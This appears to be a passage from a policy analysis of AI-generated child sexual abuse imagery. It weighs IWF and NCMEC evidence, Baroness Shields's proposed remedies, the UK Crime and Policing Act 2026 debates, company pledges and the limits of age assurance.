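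Reports of abuse images found in training data matter because a model trained on such images may become better at producing them. But a chart of NCMEC's totals, from 4,700 to 67,000 to more than a million, would combine these reports with reports of material that users made or tried to make. Until NCMEC separates the two, the 2025 figure should not be used as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse imagery.

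### Realism and harm to real children

The IWF has strong evidence that AI images are realistic, though it is mostly expert judgement. Its analysts used to recognise these images by a polished, airbrushed look, but by 2025 they were also seeing grainy, badly lit pictures that resembled ordinary snapshots. Videos with several people still show faults, usually in the background. The 90% figure from the forum study also supports the IWF's view, as does the admission that analysts often depend on recognising the victim. The analysts look at abuse imagery for a living and have little reason to exaggerate how easily AI images fool them.

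The harm to real children is also well established, at least for those whose likenesses offenders use. *Harm without limits* reports that analysts found 202 AI models offered on one dark-web forum in December 2025, some built to reproduce identified abuse victims, child actors or young sports stars. The IWF has followed one such victim, whom it calls Olivia, for years. A man she trusted abused her when she was between three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders can download AI models of her for free.

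Surveys can estimate how many children are affected, which counts of files cannot. A study of 11 countries by UNICEF and its partners, cited by the IWF, found that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. That figure must be an extrapolation, since nobody interviewed that many children. In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

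The IWF also claims that AI-generated material increases the risk that viewers will abuse a child in person. Its main evidence is a 2021 survey by the Finnish charity Protect Children, in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with children after viewing abuse material. The survey covered abuse material in general and predates the current generators. It also relies on anonymous self-reports and cannot show whether viewing the material caused respondents to seek contact. The risk is plausible enough to take seriously, but nobody has measured it for AI-generated images.

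### The strain on police and hotlines

In Abu Dhabi, Shields spoke about the limits of hash matching. The IWF adds that investigators may waste time searching for a child who does not exist, or overlook a real child because they think the picture is fake. It also warns that defendants may claim real photographs are AI-made, though it says such arguments are still limited.

Most of this comes from other bodies' analyses, and the IWF gives no figure for hours lost or rescues delayed. It does cite a February 2025 operation in which Europol, the EU's police agency, helped 19 countries pursue a group that distributed fully AI-generated material. Police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25, and Europol said the lack of national laws had made the investigation exceptionally difficult. That obstacle was legal and had little to do with volume. AI-generated material makes up 1.6% of the IWF's criminal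 files, so it cannot yet take up most of its analysts' time. The million reports to NCMEC are better evidence of strain, because NCMEC complained that Amazon's reports lacked the details of origin that police would need to act on them.

### Grooming and sextortion

The evidence is weakest for the claim that AI lets offenders groom children on a larger scale. The IWF writes that offenders "may" use synthetic images and voices to pose as a child's peers, which is a forecast. The chatbots it has investigated since June 2025 play child characters for adult users, and some offer illegal images alongside the conversation. These chatbots are a serious matter, but because their users are adults, they are not evidence that software is approaching children.

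Sextortion with faked images does happen. Girls have told the IWF that blackmailers used AI to make them appear naked, and at least two young people sent Report Remove deepfake videos that seemed to have been made from an ordinary selfie. The IWF has not published a count of such cases, and in its 2025 data it still described the use of AI images in extortion as a concern.

Total sextortion reports to Report Remove had already passed the 2025 figure by autumn 2026, and 95% involved boys, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. But the AI-generated stills that the IWF finds are almost all of girls. If most sextortion used faked images, far more boys should appear in those stills, unless blackmailers keep the images in private messages that the IWF's analysts never see.

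## The remedies Shields called for and what followed, 2024 to 2026

Shields ended her Abu Dhabi keynote in December 2024 with requests to each group in the room. She asked companies to redesign their recommendation algorithms to put safety before engagement, and to use AI to spot grooming before it leads to abuse. She also wanted them to adopt age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, from document checks to facial age estimation. She said these tools already existed, so companies had "no need to wait for regulations to compel action". She wanted governments to impose penalties too large to write off as a business cost, and urged the US Congress to pass a children's online safety bill that had only weeks left to pass.

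Her November 2025 essay focused more on how companies are run. Shields called for independent auditors with real access to system data, openness about training data and what a system is optimised to do, and incentives that reward responsible companies. She now described age assurance as "a necessary baseline" and said that products built to exploit or manipulate children have no legitimate purpose and should not exist. In Delhi in February 2026, she asked for age-appropriate settings by default and an "age key" that a child could carry between services.

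Few of these proposals deal directly with AI-generated abuse material. Openness about training data does, since it could reveal whether a model was trained on abuse images. Her remark about products that should not exist would cover nudify apps, though she didn't name them there. Most of the other proposals protect children as users of a service, so they may not help a girl whose classmate alters her photograph with an app she has never used.

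### Incentives and regulation

Shields argues in the essay that the problem is companies' incentives rather than their intentions. She writes that she has built such systems herself, and that many of the people building them today understand the risks. But if a company earns more the longer people stay, and children stay longest, it has to choose between protecting children and growing. She concludes that voluntary action alone cannot be the foundation of child protection, "because incentives overpower ethics". She had made a similar point about disinformation in the Lords in July 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *2 Baroness Shields debates involving the Ministry of Defence* (2026), saying that governments had sought voluntary cooperation for more than a decade and were still reacting to harms without addressing the business models behind them.

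In the essay, Shields calls regulation "essential" but writes that it "cannot be the primary mechanism". She argues that laws change more slowly than technology and come after the harm, and that companies release products worldwide faster than anyone can enforce rules on them. Most of all, she wants a change inside companies that makes safety commercially worthwhile.

That is hard to reconcile with the rest of her argument. If ethics cannot overcome incentives, companies will not change their own incentives out of conscience, and somebody outside has to make safety profitable. Customers, advertisers and courts can help, but legislation is the most obvious way. Her own list depends on legislation, since a company with something to hide will not open its systems to auditors unless somebody can force it to.

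Her position makes more sense if she distrusts only regulation written after a harm has occurred, for one harm at a time. She said in Delhi that six or seven countries had rushed through laws against deepfakes after a crisis, and that governments should step back and think about safety from the ground up. That leaves room for laws that apply before release. But according to the transcript published by Digital Watch, she then said that safety by design "has to come through consultation with the companies", and that she was optimistic because AI developers were much more receptive than social media companies had been. Being receptive is an intention, and three months earlier she had argued that intentions were not the issue. AI developers may have different incentives from social media companies, since a company that charges a flat subscription gains little from an extra hour of a child's time.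 She did not make that argument, and it wouldn't cover companion apps that sell attachment.

The incentives argument also applies less to abuse imagery than to feeds and companions. Nudify apps make their money from fake nudes, not from holding a child's attention, and an offender who adapts an AI model at home is not running a business. Criminal law suits both cases better, and it is the area where British legislators did the most.

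### What became of the proposals

Other people carried all the measures below. Some match her proposals only loosely, and the Thorn commitments came before them.

| Shields's proposal | Nearest measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No products built to exploit children | UK offence covering AI tools made for abuse imagery | Passed April 2026; not in force in late July |
| No products built to exploit children | UK ban on nudify apps | Passed April 2026 |
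| Independent audits | Authorised testing of AI models in the UK | Allowed, not compulsory |
| Independent audits | Compulsory risk assessment by AI services | Rejected by the Lords, March 2026 |
| Openness about training data | Thorn and All Tech Is Human commitments | Voluntary, April 2024 |
| US children's online safety law | Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Age assurance and age-appropriate defaults | OpenAI's restricted model for under-18s | Company policy |

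The American bill, which Shields called the Kids Online Safety & Protection Act, would have made platforms responsible for design features that harm minors and given teenagers stronger privacy rights. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it, and it lapsed a month after her speech. Senators reintroduced its main part in May 2025. The same month, a different bill, the Take It Down Act, became the federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes.

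Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online, complained in March 2026 that civil penalties under Britain's Online Safety Act had so far amounted to one fine of £55,000. The regulator, Ofcom, had by then announced larger fines, including one of £1 million against a pornography company, so she was probably counting only what companies had paid. These are small sums for a large technology company.

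### The ban on AI tools made for abuse imagery

The Crime and Policing Bill became law on 29 April 2026. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, which can be a program, a file or an online service. People who had no reason to suspect what they held have a defence, and a hosting company is not liable if it promptly removes such a tool after learning of it. In late July the official text still marked the section as prospective, meaning not yet in force, and gave no start date.

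Before this section, AI-generated abuse images were already illegal, but the models that offenders had adapted to make them were not, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026). The offence lets police act on a model before anyone has used it to make an image, so it is less of a post-harm law than the ones Shields criticised. But it "will not criminalise AI developers", according to the same factsheet. It does not cover a general-purpose model that produces abuse images because its makers took too little care, since nobody made or adapted the model for that purpose.

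Kidron had campaigned for the offence and told the Lords that ministers "deliberately narrowed" her original version, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*. She said officials had kept it out of two earlier bills by citing the same legal and operational difficulties they now cited against going further.

Developers risk committing a crime if they test whether a model can produce abuse images, so the Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to carry out such tests. Kidron welcomed this but called it "permission, not obligation", and proposed an amendment to make risk assessment compulsory. It would have required online services, including generative AI services, to assess whether people could use them to make abuse images, report any risk within two working days and agree within 14 days on steps to reduce it. Companies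 outside the Online Safety Act would have answered to the National Crime Agency, with penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) covers the debate of 2 March. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, argued that developers should have to check their models before release, because enforcement afterwards comes too late for the child. Another supporter of the amendment said a legal duty to assess risk would also help parents to sue. The Conservative front bench agreed with the aim but asked what standard the companies' assessments would have to meet, and what would happen if one was superficial. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, said the amendment duplicated existing rules, could create legal uncertainty and would divert police resources from catching offenders. He offered a separate power to bring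 more AI services under the Online Safety Act.

The question about standards was fair, though Ofcom could have answered it in guidance, as it does for other duties. The claim of duplication was weaker. Kidron had asked that day whether the minister's new power, or any existing rule, would cover general-purpose generative models, and said nobody could tell her that either would. She forced a vote and lost 121 to 145, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

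### Nudify apps and chatbots

The Act also bans nudify apps and requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid report, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). Shields had warned about these apps at the Fortune conference in May 2025, but others pressed the issue in the Lords, notably Baroness Bertin, a Conservative who had led an independent review of pornography. Bertin initially proposed making it a crime to possess such a tool. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, objected that this would not cover suppliers and could apply to legitimate medical software. The government later proposed its own offence of making, adapting or supplying a generator of intimate images.

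Kidron objected that this offence, too, would not cover general-purpose software whose makers had not bothered to add protections. Levitt replied that the criminal law very rarely punishes accidents, and that regulation may sometimes be the better tool. Kidron answered that someone who accidentally poisons children's food does not "get a free pass". Levitt was right about the usual rule, but her point supports a regulatory duty on developers, which the government had opposed earlier that day.

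Ministers were also cautious about chatbots. On 18 March the Lords approved a set of amendments from Kidron that would have made it a crime to supply a chatbot that produces certain harmful content, as the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes. The same day they voted by 83 to 64 for the government's alternative, a power to amend the Online Safety Act by regulation, according to UK Parliament. The Commons did not accept the offences Kidron proposed. On 16 April she asked the Lords to insist on them and lost by 115 to 121, according to UK Parliament. Ministers instead offered a progress report by the end of the year.

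UKTN reported that the Act requires chatbots to protect users from illegal content, but the clause the Lords passed in March only lets ministers write such rules. Kidron complained that the clause covers only illegal content, which leaves out much of the emotional manipulation that Shields warns about.

In PoliticsHome's *Children must not be collateral damage in the race to AI* (2026), Chris Sherwood, chief executive of the children's charity NSPCC, called the ban on abuse-image tools "a vital step forward" but said Britain could not regulate AI "only at the point where it becomes criminal". His objection is similar to Shields's complaint about regulating after harm has occurred, but unlike her, he wants the government to supply the remedy.

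### Shields's record in the Lords

Shields has given no speech in the Lords about AI-generated abuse material. Between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2026 she spoke in two debates, both on a King's Speech. In July 2024 she spoke about disinformation and the algorithms that spread it. In May 2026 she complained that the King's Speech had left out AI, warned that a few companies were shaping systems that most countries would inherit, and urged Britain to put the matter at the top of the agenda for its 2027 G20 presidency. Neither speech mentions abuse imagery or children's safety. Before 2024 she had last spoken in May 2020, about AI and Covid-19, according to Parallel Parliament.

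Shields also did not vote on Kidron's risk-assessment duty on 2 March or on the chatbot offences on 16 April. She did vote on the bill on 25 March and twice on 22 April. Solicitor News describes a proposal to make platforms report how quickly they remove content, and the vote on 25 March was probably on that proposal. 168 Conservatives voted the same way as Shields, according to Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Shields Alert Sample* (2026).

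Peers miss votes for many reasons, and the Lords does not record deliberate abstentions, so her absence does not show that she opposed either measure. It is still notable because Kidron's duty was the closest Parliament came to requiring safety work before release, which Shields had called for in Delhi ten days earlier. Eleven Conservatives voted for the duty. Shields has influenced this subject through conferences, the film and WeProtect, while Kidron, Bertin and others did the legislative work.

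### What companies promised

In Abu Dhabi Shields praised an agreement brokered by Thorn and All Tech Is Human (which she called "All Things Human"). In April 2024 companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised to keep abuse images out of their training data and to test whether their models could produce such material. Shields said the companies had committed to ensuring that nobody uses their technology to make such material, which no company can ensure once people can download and alter its model.

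The agreement is voluntary, so by Shields's own reasoning it should achieve little where it conflicts with profit. At least one signatory, Amazon, has done the kind of work it promised. It scanned its training data, and those scans produced most of the million AI-related reports NCMEC received in 2025. Amazon may have done this without the agreement, and the scans also show how much suspected abuse material a company can gather before checking for it.

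The declaration adopted at the Vatican meeting where Shields spoke in November 2025 is much vaguer. In Fondazione Child and the Child Dignity Alliance's *The Dignity of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, signatories acknowledge that people use AI to create and distribute abuse material, and commit to six "pillars", from protection and safety to solidarity between faiths and generations. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and TikTok signed, as did WeProtect and Childlight, but Meta is not on the list. The text calls for signatories to establish safeguards that "seek to prevent" abuse and to "encourage" ethical AI, but it sets no deadline and provides for no audit or penalty, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken it. Shields called it a framework and said the harder work was still to come.

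OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described more concrete measures in Delhi. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said the company uses signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. Users it judges to be minors, or is unsure about, get a version that restricts violence, sexual conversation and mental health topics. Parents can turn off the chatbot's memory, set time limits and receive alerts. The company also rules out advertising targeted at children and, until better safeguards exist, chatbots made specifically for them. Lehane wanted an outside body, such as a state attorney general in the United States, to check that companies do what they say. This comes close to the independent audit Shields had asked for, but it was only a proposal at the time.

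Shields had praised the same measures a few minutes earlier, but described them as an age gate that stops under-18s from using the model. According to Lehane, teenagers can still use a restricted version of ChatGPT, which is closer to the age-appropriate experience Shields says she wants. The restricted version protects children who use ChatGPT, but does not stop adults from making abuse images with another company's model.

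### The case for and against age assurance

Age assurance is the remedy Shields has pressed most consistently. She came to favor it more as governments turned to banning children from social media. In Abu Dhabi she said such bans "may seem extreme" but blamed them on the platforms' failures. Later, in Delhi, she called a ban a "blunt instrument" that also takes away the benefits of being online. She argued that reliable age checks would instead let companies tailor a service to a child's maturity. But a ban also requires age checks, so most objections to age checks apply to both policies.

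The best-known objection to age checks concerns privacy. To identify which users are children, a service has to check everyone, including adults, and the check may involve a passport or a face scan. Shields replied that cryptography and biometrics now make it possible to establish age while preserving privacy, and that companies therefore have no excuse left. Her example was the age key. A user proves their age once, by a method the first platform considers reliable, and receives a key that other services accept.

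In principle this works, because a website can learn that a visitor is under 18 without learning the visitor's name or date of birth. But someone still has to do the first age check, and a key that "travels with the child everywhere they go online" could help companies track that child unless its designers prevent it. Shields did not explain how they would prevent it. Lehane, on the same panel, said that privacy rules in Europe limit how well OpenAI can check ages there, so OpenAI, at least, does not consider the problem solved.

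Age checks also make mistakes and exclude people. Adults without identity documents may be unable to prove their age, and software that estimates age from a face is least useful for people close to the age limit. OpenAI gives users whose age is in doubt the restricted version, which is gentler than locking them out but will treat some adults as children. Children can also borrow a parent's phone or an older sibling's account. A portable key could make this worse, because one wrong key would work on every service that accepts it.

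The biggest limitation of age assurance against AI-generated abuse material is that many offenders never face an age check, because they run models on their own computers. Most would pass one anyway because they are adults. Age assurance could make it harder for adults to pose as children on a gaming or messaging service, and could keep younger children away from sexualised chatbots, but it does not protect a child whose photograph somebody has copied from a school website.

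### Her interests

The age key Shields recommended in Delhi comes from a body she called the Open Age Alliance. Her biography says she chairs the OpenAge Initiative, apparently the same organisation, which is working on "universal, privacy-preserving age assurance". She did not mention a role there when she recommended the key, but the biography gives no starting date, so she may have become chair later.

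She is also executive chair of the Responsible AI Future Foundation, which signed the Vatican declaration. The foundation helps countries in the Global South acquire their own AI infrastructure and rules, which is close to the subject of her May 2026 speech. Shields has declared shares in two companies in the Lords register of interests: BenevolentAI and her own company, Precognition, which advises on developing AI products.

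None of this makes her arguments wrong, and campaigners often lead organisations that promote the solutions they believe in. But the biography does not name the funders of OpenAge or the foundation. If companies that sell age checks are among OpenAge's backers, they stand to gain when she tells governments that every service should check ages.
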